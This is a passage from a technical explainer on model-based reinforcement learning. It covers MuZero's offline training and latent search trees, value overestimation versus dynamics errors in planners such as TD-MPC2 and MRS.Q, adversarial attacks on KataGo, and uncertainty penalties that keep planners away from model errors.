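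The first large test of offline MuZero found little sign of this. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) trained a version called MuZero Unplugged on recordings of 46 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game. MuZero Unplugged runs MuZero's search on recorded states and trains the network to match the results. Unlike most offline methods, it has no correction for unfamiliar actions. In 44 of the games it matched or beat the agent that produced the recordings, and in the other two it did slightly worse.

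Search also still improved play. MuZero Unplugged had a median score of 265% when it chose its actions by search and 203% when it used the policy network alone, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the agent whose play was recorded. If its searches had mostly found prediction errors, choosing actions by search should have lowered the score.

Such large data sets may leave few gaps for a search to find. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained on 1% of the recordings in five games. MuZero Unplugged did much better than three other offline methods in three of the games. But in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, it scored −16.2, while a method designed to keep its value estimates low scored 19.3. With 10% of the recordings, MuZero Unplugged reached 15.6. The weak result with 1% could come from the search exploiting model errors or from a network that had learned too little.

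Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, argue that tree search is a poor choice for offline training. As the search goes deeper, it can leave the region the recordings cover, and its errors compound. The search results then become training targets, so the errors pass into the policy.

Their method, ROSMO, looks only one step ahead. For each action, it adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the predicted next state, then raises the action's probability if this total exceeds the value of the current state. Since even one step can lead outside the recordings, another loss term pulls the policy towards recorded actions that appear better than average. On the Atari recordings, ROSMO scored 194% and MuZero Unplugged 151%, both averaged over the middle half of the results. ROSMO reached 150% in one hour, while MuZero Unplugged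 took 17.8 hours.

The result shows that offline training doesn't need deep search, at least on these games. It is less clear that deep search was harmful, because some of the 43-point difference may come from ROSMO's pull towards recorded actions, which MuZero Unplugged lacks.

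## Can a person read MuZero's search tree?

A person can read part of MuZero's search tree. Like AlphaZero's, it records which actions the search considered, how often it visited them and what value it gave them. But AlphaZero's tree also contains the position after each move, whereas MuZero's has a latent state predicted by its network in its place. Researchers have trained *decoders*, networks that turn these latent states back into pictures of the game. In board games, the pictures are clear for the first few moves and then blur. They are less accurate in Atari games.

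### What a node contains

When AlphaZero plays chess, each node in its search tree is a legal position that a person could set up on a board. In MuZero's tree, each node is an array of numbers together with the move that led to it. For chess, the array has 16,384 numbers, 256 for each of the 64 squares, and none of them has to represent a piece.

In an appendix, Schrittwieser and colleagues list three ways in which AlphaZero's search uses the rules and describe what MuZero does instead.

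| | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | The rules determine it | The dynamics function predicts it |
| Available moves | The search excludes illegal moves at every node | The search excludes illegal moves only at the root |
| End of the game | The search stops and uses the actual result | The search can continue and always uses the network's value |

Below the root, the search can choose any action on a fixed list. For chess, the list includes illegal moves, such as those that would move a piece past the edge of the board. The policy network normally gives illegal moves a very low prior, but if the search tries one, the dynamics function returns a latent state as it would for any other move.

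MuZero's training treats the final state of a game as *absorbing*, meaning that the game stays there whatever the players do. The network should therefore learn to predict the same value at every step after the end. If it does, the nodes that the search adds past the end are fictitious but don't harm the search. *Pseudocode for MuZero Unplugged*, posted by ipsec, has the same design. It restricts the search to legal actions only at the root, and its value target after the end of an Atari game is 0 because no more reward can follow.

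In a board game, a reader can recover the missing position at every legal node by playing the recorded moves from the root under the real rules. But that position doesn't reveal what the node's latent state represents, and the network's value depends on the latent state.

### Encoded and predicted states drift apart

In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues plotted the latent states of small MuZero agents trained on Cart Pole and Mountain Car. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The agents' latent states consisted of only four or eight numbers, which the researchers reduced to three dimensions for plotting.

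The real state in Mountain Car is the car's position and velocity. When de Vries and colleagues encoded every combination of the two on a grid, the latent states formed a curved sheet on which much of the grid was still recognisable, although training had not required the network to preserve it. The network had also rearranged the grid so that states lay close together if the car could quickly get from one to the other.

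They then plotted one successful run as two paths through the latent space. For the first, they encoded every real observation. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and unrolled the dynamics function with the same actions. Both paths represent the same events, but they passed through different regions of the space, and this happened repeatedly in other experiments. The paths can still agree on rewards and values, which are what MuZero's loss measures. But every node below the root of the search tree is a predicted state, so knowing what encoded states mean may be of little help to a person trying to read the tree.

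De Vries and colleagues tried two additional loss terms to keep the paths together:

consistency loss = Σₖ ‖h(oₜ₊ₖ) − sₖ‖²

reconstruction loss = Σₖ ‖oₜ₊ₖ − d(sₖ)‖²

Here sₖ is the latent state after k unrolled steps, oₜ₊ₖ is the agent's real observation at that step, h is the representation function, and d is a decoder. The consistency loss pulls each predicted state towards the encoding of the real observation. The reconstruction loss trains the network so that the decoder can recover the observation from the predicted state.

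Both losses brought the paths closer together, and the consistency loss worked better. On Mountain Car, both also made the agent learn faster, though every version eventually performed equally well. Neither helped on Cart Pole.

The predictions were still useful despite the drift. In another test on Mountain Car, agents saw the real state only at fixed intervals and relied on their models in between. All versions, including plain MuZero, solved the task when they saw the state every ten steps. When they saw it every 200 steps, only a version trained with the consistency loss solved the task. The test used a single training run of each version.

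### Decoding states from five games

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, applied both losses to more complex games. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, on Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, and on the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. A decoder trained along with each agent, using the combined loss

L = L(MuZero) + λ_d · L(reconstruction) + λ_c · L(consistency)

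For the board games, they set λ_d to 1 and left out the consistency loss. Atari images are harder to reconstruct, so they raised λ_d to 25 and set λ_c to 1 for those games.

Adding a decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength. The Go agent gained 89 Elo points over a version without a decoder, enough to score about 62% against it, and the Gomoku agent gained 49. The score was 6% lower in Breakout, 21% higher in Ms. Pacman and almost unchanged in Pong. Some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs. When Guei and colleagues trained Go agents with eight combinations of loss weights, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend.

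They first decoded latent states that came directly from observations, without any unrolling. For positions from late in training, the decoder placed the stones correctly in the board games and got most outlines right in Atari. For positions from early in training, which the finished agent would rarely reach, it produced blurry stones in the wrong places and blurred or left out Atari objects.

Guei and colleagues then unrolled the dynamics function along the moves of recorded games. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurry after 20. The errors were larger in Atari, especially for small moving objects such as the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and the ball in Pong. They also plotted the decoded pictures over whole games. In the board games, the pictures followed the real game even when the model had unrolled everything from the first move. In Atari, the pictures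 followed the real game only when the model had unrolled five steps, the number used in training.

Searches go deeper than five steps. Guei and colleagues report that search trees average about 15 steps deep with 400 simulations in Go and Gomoku, and with only 50 simulations in Pong. Even an Atari search with few simulations therefore contains many nodes whose pictures are unreliable.

A bad picture doesn't always mean a bad latent state. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even without unrolling, yet the agent averaged 359 points, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball. The ball covers only a few of the image's 9,216 pixels, so omitting it probably adds little to the reconstruction loss.

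### A decoded Gomoku tree

Guei and colleagues also decoded part of a search tree from Gomoku. Next to each decoded board, they drew the board that the recorded moves would really produce. They discuss ten nodes, the root R and nodes A to I.

| Nodes | What happens there | Decoded board |
|---|---|---|
| R, A, B, D, E | Valid positions | Clear and accurate |
| C | A player puts a stone on an occupied point | Blurry |
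| F | White completes five in a row after Black has already won | Blurry |
| G, H, I | Play continues after Black's win | Blurry |

White's five in a row at F did not affect the value, which still showed a win for Black. At G, H and I, the value favoured Black even more than at E. The network had in effect learned that the game was over, although the search kept adding moves. Someone who read only the moves could easily conclude that MuZero had found a threat from White.

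Every invalid node in this example is blurry and every valid one is clear, so blur might be a warning sign, though ten nodes from one tree are little evidence. Guei and colleagues interpret blur as a sign that MuZero is unfamiliar with the state. Pictures also blur in legal positions that are unusual or many steps ahead, so a reader can't tell from blur alone whether a node is invalid. Guei and colleagues have put the trained agents and their decoders online, so others could check many more trees.

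### Nodes after the end of the game

Guei and colleagues measured the share of nodes in Gomoku search trees that lie past the end of the game. The share rose in the last few moves and was higher in larger trees, such as those with 1,600 simulations. They explain that the search has to add such nodes as it runs out of valid moves.

The board is far from full at that stage, since Gomoku games typically last 30 to 40 moves and the board has 225 points. The main reason is probably that the search favours winning moves. When AlphaZero's search returns to a won position, it records the result again and adds nothing to the tree. MuZero's search has to create a new node in every simulation, so each return to the won position adds another move after the end of the game. A large subtree below a winning move therefore doesn't mean that MuZero analysed the win in depth.

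To test the values at such nodes, Guei and colleagues unrolled the model from the first move to the last in 500 recorded games, then for 100 steps past the end of each. The predicted values stayed close to the actual result for about ten of those extra steps. MuZero's training unrolls the model only five steps at a time, so it covers at most five steps past the end. The network had therefore generalised somewhat beyond its training.

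This supports the design described by Schrittwieser and colleagues, at least for trees that don't run far past the end of the game. It doesn't cover illegal moves in an unfinished game, such as the one at node C. The training games contain no examples of what follows an illegal move, and Guei and colleagues did not measure how accurate the values are after one.

### What a clear picture leaves open

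With λ_d below 1, Guei and colleagues' Go decoder still drew clear boards, but it misplaced stones in a *ko*, a position where players could recapture single stones forever if the rules allowed it. The model had not unrolled any steps in this test, so the dynamics function could not have caused the error. The highest-rated of the eight Go agents used a λ_d of 0.1, which suggests that an agent can play well with a less accurate decoder.

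The dynamics function can also produce a clear but false board. If it fails to remove a captured group of stones, the latent state may closely resemble that of an ordinary position in which the group is still alive, and the decoder would draw that position clearly. A reader would notice the mistake only by working out the move under the real rules. Nearly all of the adversarial plans in Tian and colleagues' study likewise ended in predicted states that looked as normal as real ones.

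The decoder also changes the model it is meant to reveal. Its loss trains the representation and dynamics functions to preserve what the agent sees, which the original MuZero's loss does not require. In Breakout, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong when λ_d was 15 or less, and they became much clearer with the consistency loss. The experiment therefore shows that MuZero can learn latent states that can be decoded, but an ordinary MuZero agent's latent states may not contain a full picture of the game. One could avoid this problem by training a decoder on a finished agent without changing the agent's network.

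Guei and colleagues' agents are also small. Their networks had two or three residual blocks (a repeated building unit), compared with 16 in the original MuZero. They trained with 16 simulations per move in board games and 18 in Atari, while the original used 800 and 50. Their agent averaged 4,529 points in Ms. Pacman, while the original scored 243,401 under different test conditions. Stronger agents might have more accurate models, but their latent states might also be harder to decode.

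Making the latent states readable may reduce performance when data are scarce. In the bachelor's thesis *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, Popovici (2025) tested the two losses separately on the same three Atari games, with only 100,000 steps of experience, or about two hours of play. The consistency loss improved scores in some cases, while the reconstruction loss did not improve them and could make them worse. Both losses were very sensitive to their weights, and a weight that worked for one game did not always work for another.

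### Do the errors average out?

If MuZero's predicted states become less accurate with depth, its strong play needs explaining. Guei and colleagues attribute it to the search's use of averages, since some values in a branch are too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel.

They tested this on recorded games. At each position, they averaged the model's values for the next N steps and compared the result with the average of the network's values for the real observations at the same steps. They used N = 1, 15 and 30 to imitate trees of increasing depth.

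- In Go, the error was much lower for N = 15 and N = 30 than for N = 1, as the explanation predicts.
- In Gomoku, the error levelled off at about 0.2. The results for 15 and 30 steps were nearly identical, because most games end before 30 further steps are available.
- In Pong, averaging made no significant difference. Guei and colleagues infer that the model's values there are consistently too high or consistently too low, by a limited amount.

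Guei and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on the standard proof that MCTS eventually settles on the best action. The proof still applies if the average error in each action's value shrinks to zero as the number of simulations grows, and they conclude that "any arbitrary zero-mean noise does not alter the asymptotic guarantee".

Errors that average zero over all states may not average zero over the states that the search visits. MCTS mostly visits continuations with high estimated values, so overrated ones count more in the average. The test on recorded games can't detect this effect because its states come from moves already played, not from a new search through the model.

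The Pong result is also a problem for the explanation. Averaging can't remove an error that always has the same sign, and such an error can change the agent's choice if it is larger for some actions than for others.

The test also detects only the error that unrolling adds, because it compares the model's values with the network's own values for real observations. If the network misjudges a position in the same way from the unrolled state and from the real observation, the measured error is zero.

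The preference for overrated continuations should do less damage in two-player games, because the search also selects errors that favour the opponent, and the two effects can partly offset each other. In Atari the search tree has no opponent, so the search favours overestimates at every level.

### More simulations in the five games

Guei and colleagues then varied the number of simulations per move for the trained agents. In Go and Gomoku, longer searches kept improving play. In Pong, the agent consistently achieved the best possible score regardless of the number of simulations. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once searches reached thousands of simulations.

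They suggest that errors accumulate during unrolling and eventually harm the search in these two games. This fits the decoded pictures, which were better in the board games. But the difference between one-player and two-player search could also explain the result, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Searching deeper can lead to worse decisions even when the search uses the exact rules instead of a learned dynamics model. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reviews such cases, which researchers first found in artificial games in the 1980s. A later analysis concluded that the effect is strongest when there are many possible moves, neighbouring positions differ widely in value, and the evaluation function can return only a few distinct values. The effect is not widespread in real games, but it occurs in parts of chess and in some variants of the board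 game Kalah, and researchers have also observed it in single-agent tasks.

Guei and colleagues did not repeat the long searches using the real game instead of the learned model, so their results don't show whether the drop in Breakout and Ms. Pacman came from the predicted states, the values the network assigns to them, or both.

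## Is the dynamics model to blame, or the value estimate?

Either the dynamics model or the value estimate can be at fault, depending largely on how far the planner looks ahead before it relies on a value function. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) argues that overestimated values often matter more than errors in the dynamics model, which are the usual explanation. In the paper's tests, planning made one agent worse and another better, although their dynamics models were similarly accurate.

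### One planner, two agents

The agents TD-MPC2 and MR.Q control simulated robots. Both learn an encoder, a dynamics model, a value function and a policy network. TD-MPC2 plans each action, while MR.Q acts directly from its policy network. MR.Q learns to predict the next state only to give its other networks a useful representation. Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2, then compared each agent's scores with and without planning.

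The planner is a form of MPPI. In each of six rounds it compares 512 action sequences, 24 of them suggested by the policy network. It looks only three steps ahead and rates a sequence by

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ · Q(s₃, π(s₃))

The first three terms are the predicted rewards. In the last term, s₃ is the predicted state after three steps, π(s₃) is the action the policy network would take there, and Q is the value function's estimate for that action. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every step earns a reward of 1. The three rewards then contribute about 3 to a total of 100, and the value estimate contributes the other 97. The dynamics model's errors have little time to compound over three steps, while an error in the value function affects almost the entire rating.

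The table shows five of the 17 tasks. The rating error is the average gap between a sequence's rating and its real return, so it includes errors from both the dynamics model and the value function.

| Task | Agent | Dynamics error (× 10⁻⁵) | Rating error | Change in score from planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | MR.Q | 3.0 | 12.5 | −263 |
| Walker, running | TD-MPC2 | 4.4 | 12.2 | +158 |
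| Humanoid, standing | MR.Q | 5.3 | 4.0 | −757 |
| Humanoid, standing | TD-MPC2 | 3.4 | 41.2 | +234 |
| Dog, standing | MR.Q | 8.6 | 15.5 | −238 |
| Dog, standing | TD-MPC2 | 4.4 | 3.7 | −349 |
| HalfCheetah | MR.Q | 5.4 | 208 | −8,395 |
| HalfCheetah | TD-MPC2 | 15.9 | 59.7 | +6,502 |
| Ant | MR.Q | 4.8 | 137 | +166 |
| Ant | TD-MPC2 | 11.5 | 539 | −1,901 |

The first three tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where scores run up to 1,000. Planning lowered MR.Q's score on all 12 tasks from that suite and raised TD-MPC2's score on all but one. The other five tasks, including HalfCheetah and Ant, come from a collection called Gym. Planning lowered each agent's score on four of those five, so it doesn't reliably help TD-MPC2 either.

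Average accuracy can't explain this pattern, since MR.Q had the lower dynamics error on 13 of the 17 tasks. But Chang and colleagues measured the errors on states and actions from the trained agents' own runs, not on all the sequences the planner compares. MR.Q's planner may therefore also have exploited rare errors in the dynamics model, as Lutter and colleagues' planner did with the ball and cup.

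### How planning inflates the values

Both agents train their value function on stored steps from real runs. For a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the training target is

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

The target uses the action that the policy network would choose in s′, but when a planner controls the agent, the stored runs contain the planner's actions. If the policy network and the planner would choose different actions, the target depends on the value of an action that the agent may never have tried.

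Suppose that in state X, action A earns 5 and action B earns 3, and either one ends the run. The value function rates A correctly but rates B at 9. The policy network learns to choose the action with the highest estimated value, so it picks B. Without a planner, the agent would take B, receive 3 and learn that the estimate was wrong. A planner in state X correctly predicts the rewards of 5 and 3 and takes A, so the agent never tries B and the estimate for B stays at 9.

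The error causes a bad choice earlier in the run. Three steps before X, the planner's lookahead ends at X, so it uses the policy network's action there and values X at 9. It therefore chooses X over another state that it correctly values at 7. When it reaches X, it takes A and earns 5 instead of 7, even though the dynamics model made no mistakes.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already described this mismatch in TD-MPC2 in their paper *TD-M(PC)²*. They compared the value function's estimates with the policy network's average return over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a hopping robot with four numbers per action, 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36, and 746% and 2,159% too high on two tasks for a humanoid with 61. The large errors did not shrink towards zero as training went on.

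Chang and colleagues instead compared the value estimates with the return of whichever policy controlled the agent. Adding the planner to MR.Q caused overestimation on nearly every task. The overestimation was smallest on Ant, the only one of the 17 tasks where planning helped. TD-MPC2's overestimation was high on the same five tasks where planning lowered its score.

Some of this correlation may come from the way they measured it. The value function is supposed to estimate the policy network's return, so wherever the planner does worse than the network, even an accurate estimate will be higher than the planner's return. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the estimates with the network's own return.

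Lin and colleagues also adapt a bound that separates the two sources of error. In the long run, a planner that looks H steps ahead loses at most

2/(1 − γᴴ) · [ C + εₚ/2 + εᵥ · γᴴ(1 + γ²)/(1 − γ)² ]

compared with the best policy. C grows in proportion to the largest error in the dynamics model, εₚ is the planner's failure to find the best-rated sequence, and εᵥ is the largest error in the value function. Because the terms add up, perfect dynamics don't remove the loss from wrong values. The bound can't show which error matters more in practice, because it is far too loose. With γ at 0.99, three steps of lookahead and rewards of at most 1, a dynamics error of 0.01 alone allows a loss of 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. A value error of 0.01 allows a loss of about 12,900.

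MuZero should be less affected by this mismatch because its policy network learns to imitate the search, and its value targets come from games in which the search chose the moves.

### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

To counter the overestimation, Chang and colleagues built MRS.Q, which adds the planner to MR.Q and trains ten value functions instead of two. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates in the training targets and when it rates a plan. The estimates tend to differ most for actions with little data. If the ten values for action B in the example ranged from 2 to 9, MRS.Q would use 2 and the policy network would switch to A.

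MRS.Q was tested on more than 50 tasks with the same settings. The table gives average scores after a million steps, with ten training runs per task. On Gym, a score of 1 matches that of TD3, an older algorithm. The other columns are in thousands of points. HumanoidBench tests a humanoid robot with and without hands.

| Agent | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
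|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no planning | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planning | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On Gym and the Control Suite, the remedy mainly undoes the harm that planning had done. Compared with MR.Q without planning, MRS.Q did about as well on Gym, given the uncertainty in the scores, and slightly worse on the Control Suite. Planning clearly helped only on HumanoidBench, where it had helped MR.Q a little on the tasks with hands even without the remedy. Planning also slows training. A run on HalfCheetah took 53 hours with MRS.Q and 10 with MR.Q.

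Other tests varied the value estimates without changing the planner. With two value functions instead of ten, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands, but only by 0.04 on the Control Suite. When the planner rated plans by the average of the ten estimates instead of the lowest, the Gym score fell by 0.33. Giving TD-MPC2 the lowest of ten estimates raised its score by 0.11 on HumanoidBench with hands and by 0.02 to 0.07 elsewhere.

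These results are good evidence that the value estimates matter, because the method for training the dynamics model stayed the same. They don't prove that the errors began in the value function. If the dynamics model predicts an impossible state, the ten value functions will probably disagree about it, and taking the lowest estimate makes a plan that relies on that state less attractive. Using the lowest estimate may therefore also protect the agent from false predictions by its dynamics model.

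Lin and colleagues' own remedy, TD-M(PC)², changes the policy network instead. It adds a training term that favours actions the planner took, so that the value function has data on the actions it must rate. This more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on the HumanoidBench tasks where the robot has hands. A network that simply copied the planner's actions did almost as well on the two tasks where they tried it. When Chang and colleagues reran the comparison, TD-M(PC)² again doubled the score with hands but lowered it without them. They suggest that the planner's choices change too quickly during training to be a good target for imitation.

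### When a perfect model doesn't help

Chang and colleagues also describe a case in which search fails although both the dynamics model and the value function are perfect. An agent moves along a chain of states, and only the last one gives a reward. In each state, one of A actions moves it forward, and all the others send it to a dead end. The planner draws m random sequences of n actions and picks the best-rated one. Only one sequence in Aⁿ avoids the dead end, so the chance of drawing it at least once is

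1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, the chance of finding a good plan is 0.63 when the planner looks 3 steps ahead, 0.095 at 4 steps and about 1 in 10 million at 10. This is a search failure rather than exploitation, because the model correctly rates every failed sequence at 0. The agent could avoid the problem by looking one step ahead and choosing the action with the highest value. Practical planners reduce it by taking some of their samples from a policy network.

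In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Sims, Lu and colleagues studied a failure with exact dynamics that does involve overestimation. The agents learn from fixed recordings and use the dynamics model for background planning. Starting from recorded states, the model generates short runs, often of one or five steps, and the agent trains on them. Designers keep the runs short so that errors can't compound.

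When generated runs are short, the agent can reach some states only on the last step. In the corridor, suppose all the recordings start on square 1 and each generated run has two steps. The robot can then reach square 3 only at the end of a run. Training uses the estimated value of square 3 to calculate the value of stepping there from square 2, but it never includes a step that starts on square 3. If the value function rates square 3 at 50 instead of 10, training never corrects the error, and the value of stepping right from square 2 becomes 0.9 × 50 = 45. Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*. The policy learns to head for the ones with the most inflated values.

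Sims and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the learned dynamics with the real ones and changing nothing else. The table shows results for recordings from partly trained agents, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is an expert. MOBILE is a leading offline method, and RAVL is their proposed method.

| Task | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, real dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, real dynamics |
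|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

With perfect dynamics, MOBILE's score fell by more than 80% on five of nine data sets. MOBILE penalises plans where several learned dynamics models disagree. This penalty is meant to guard against errors in the dynamics, but the models also disagree more far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states tend to lie, so it discourages those states too. With the real dynamics there is no disagreement, so the penalty disappears and the value estimates explode. RAVL instead takes the lowest of several value estimates, usually ten, and doesn't depend on that disagreement.

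Sims and colleagues also checked whether false rewards could explain the exploding value estimates. Without any penalty, estimated values in the learned model rose above 10 billion. With γ at 0.99, values that high would require rewards of about 100 million per step. On the three data sets they checked, the agents received between 2 and 5 per step in the model, no more than under the real dynamics. In a simple two-dimensional world with exact dynamics, correcting the values of edge-of-reach states was enough to prevent the failure, even though these made up only 0.4% of the states sampled.

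Sims and colleagues caution that the learned dynamics models for these benchmarks are already very accurate. On harder tasks, errors in the dynamics could add to the problem. The failure also depends on training with short generated runs, so it doesn't apply directly to a planner like MuZero's, which trains on real games.

### Exact rules and wrong evaluations in Go

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, searches with the exact rules of Go, as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

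The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo ran about 4,000 simulations per move. It won 82% of 50 games at one million simulations and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Longer search helps because KataGo simulates moves with the exact rules, so the search will find the capture if it follows the right line of play. But KataGo's networks also guide the search, and their evaluations of these positions are so inaccurate that even ten million simulations often don't reveal the danger.

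KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the original adversary then hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games when the improved KataGo used about 4,000 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. A program that used a vision transformer, a different type of network, also lost to ring attacks.

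Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the fault. A program that only plays against itself may never reach the positions where its misjudgement would make it lose. Values in TD-MPC2 go uncorrected for a similar reason, because the planner avoids the actions that would expose them. In Go, though, an outside opponent had to search for the error, so the results don't show how often KataGo's own search would lead it into such positions.

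### Which experiments separate the causes

The clearest tests replace either the dynamics model or the value estimate with the true version and leave the other unchanged. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics with the true dynamics, and the failure remained, so it came from the value estimate. The Go attacks lead to the same conclusion because KataGo plans with the exact rules of the game, not a learned model of them.

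Other experiments suggest that the dynamics model is at least partly to blame. Tian and colleagues' planner on Wall used no value function, so its gain from the corrected labels must have come from a better dynamics model. Lutter and colleagues' humanoid floated only when the planner used learned dynamics. In Hamrick and colleagues' maze test, planning with the real environment delayed the harm from longer searches but didn't prevent it, so both the dynamics model and the value estimate contributed.

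Chang and colleagues' comparison of MR.Q and TD-MPC2 separates the causes less cleanly because the agents differ in more than their overestimation. For instance, TD-MPC2 has five value functions and MR.Q has two, and the agents learn their representations differently. A more direct test, which Chang and colleagues don't report, would run MR.Q's planner in the exact simulator with the same value function. If planning still lowered the score, errors in the dynamics could not be the reason.

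Their conclusion is most convincing for planners with a short lookahead. In the example with equal rewards and γ at 0.99, the value estimate makes up 97% of a plan's rating when the planner looks 3 steps ahead, but only 37% when it looks 100 steps ahead. The rest depends on rewards predicted by the dynamics model, which has many more chances to make errors over 100 steps.

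## What keeps a planner away from the model's errors?

A planner can avoid many of its model's errors by giving lower ratings to plans that the model is unlikely to predict well. It can estimate how reliable a prediction is from the disagreement between several models, or from how closely the plan resembles the training data. Designers can also limit how precisely the planner optimizes, or retrain the model on the situations that the plans lead to. Each remedy has helped in some experiments. But a disagreement penalty misses errors that all the models share, and an agent that avoids unfamiliar situations never learns about them.

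### Penalising disagreement between models

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is random, like the roll of a die (*aleatoric* uncertainty), or because the model was trained on too little data (*epistemic* uncertainty). Epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data, and it matters most for model exploitation because planners tend to find errors where data are scarce.

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn from the same recordings but start from different random parameters. Their predictions tend to agree where there are plenty of recordings and can differ widely elsewhere. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, measure the disagreement of N networks by the variance of their predictions:

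u(s, a) = Σₙ (ŝₙ − s̄)² / (N − 1)

Here ŝₙ is the next state that network n predicts, and s̄ is the average prediction. The agent then plans with a lower reward wherever the uncertainty is high:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

The factor λ sets the size of the penalty. *MOPO* (2020) uses this reward to train a policy offline, inside a learned model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes ensemble disagreement as the typical choice of u in such methods. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original MOPO experiments instead used the largest amount of noise that any network in the ensemble predicted.

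In a made-up example, three networks predict the total reward of each plan. The planner subtracts the standard deviation of the three predictions, with a weight λ of 1.

| Plan | Three predictions | Average | Standard deviation | Penalised rating | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 4, 12, 20 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 14, 15, 16 | 15 | 1 | 14 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, a planner without a penalty picks B, which has the higher average. With the penalty, it picks A, because the networks disagree about B. If C is also available, the planner picks it with or without the penalty, because all three networks overrate it by about the same amount.

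The result also depends on λ. Below about 0.29, the penalty is too small to make the planner choose A over B. Above 7, it is so large that a plan worth only 3 would beat A if all the networks agreed on its value.

Networks trained on the same recordings can easily share an error, such as the one caused by the wrong positions in the Wall data. Penalising disagreement between networks helped in that case, but less than the round-trip check did. In Lutter and colleagues' tests, averaging over five networks did not solve the problem.

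PETS, a widely used planner by Chua and colleagues, samples possible outcomes from the ensemble's networks at each step, so that uncertainty about early steps carries over to later ones. MOReL, another offline method, builds a pessimistic version of the learned environment, which can end a run with a low reward wherever the networks disagree too much. This discourages the policy from leaving the region the recordings cover. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots and combines it with a learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

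### What a penalty can guarantee

Suppose the designer knows, for every plan p, a number E(p) that is at least as large as the model's error on that plan. The penalised rating V̂(p) − E(p) is then never higher than the plan's real value. If p* is the plan with the highest penalised rating, then for any other plan p

V(p*) ≥ V̂(p*) − E(p*) ≥ V̂(p) − E(p) ≥ V(p) − 2E(p)

The chosen plan is therefore at most 2E(p) worse than p. If plan A in the example has a true value of 10 and E(A) is 1, the chosen plan has a true value of at least 8, however large the model's errors on other plans are. *MOPO* proves a guarantee of this kind for policies.

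This improves on planning without a penalty, where the simulation lemma's bound of 2B depends on the model's largest error anywhere. With a penalty, the model needs to be accurate only on one good plan.

E is hard to find. The ideal penalty would be the distance between the model's predictions and the real outcomes, but as *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, nobody can calculate this distance without knowing the real dynamics. Ensemble disagreement only estimates it. For plan C, the guarantee requires an E of at least 15, but the ensemble gives 1. A designer could multiply every estimate by 15 to be safe, but the guarantee for plan A would then allow a loss of 30, which is more than the plan is worth.

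### Keeping plans close to the recordings

A planner can also penalise plans for being unfamiliar, without comparing any predictions. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, used a network that removes noise:

1. Before planning, they cut recorded runs into short windows of observations and actions and added random noise to each window.
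2. A network g learned to recover the original window from the noisy one.
3. During planning, g receives each window x of the predicted run. It should leave a familiar window almost unchanged and shift an unfamiliar one towards the recordings.
4. The planner subtracts α‖g(x) − x‖² from the predicted reward, where α sets the size of the penalty.

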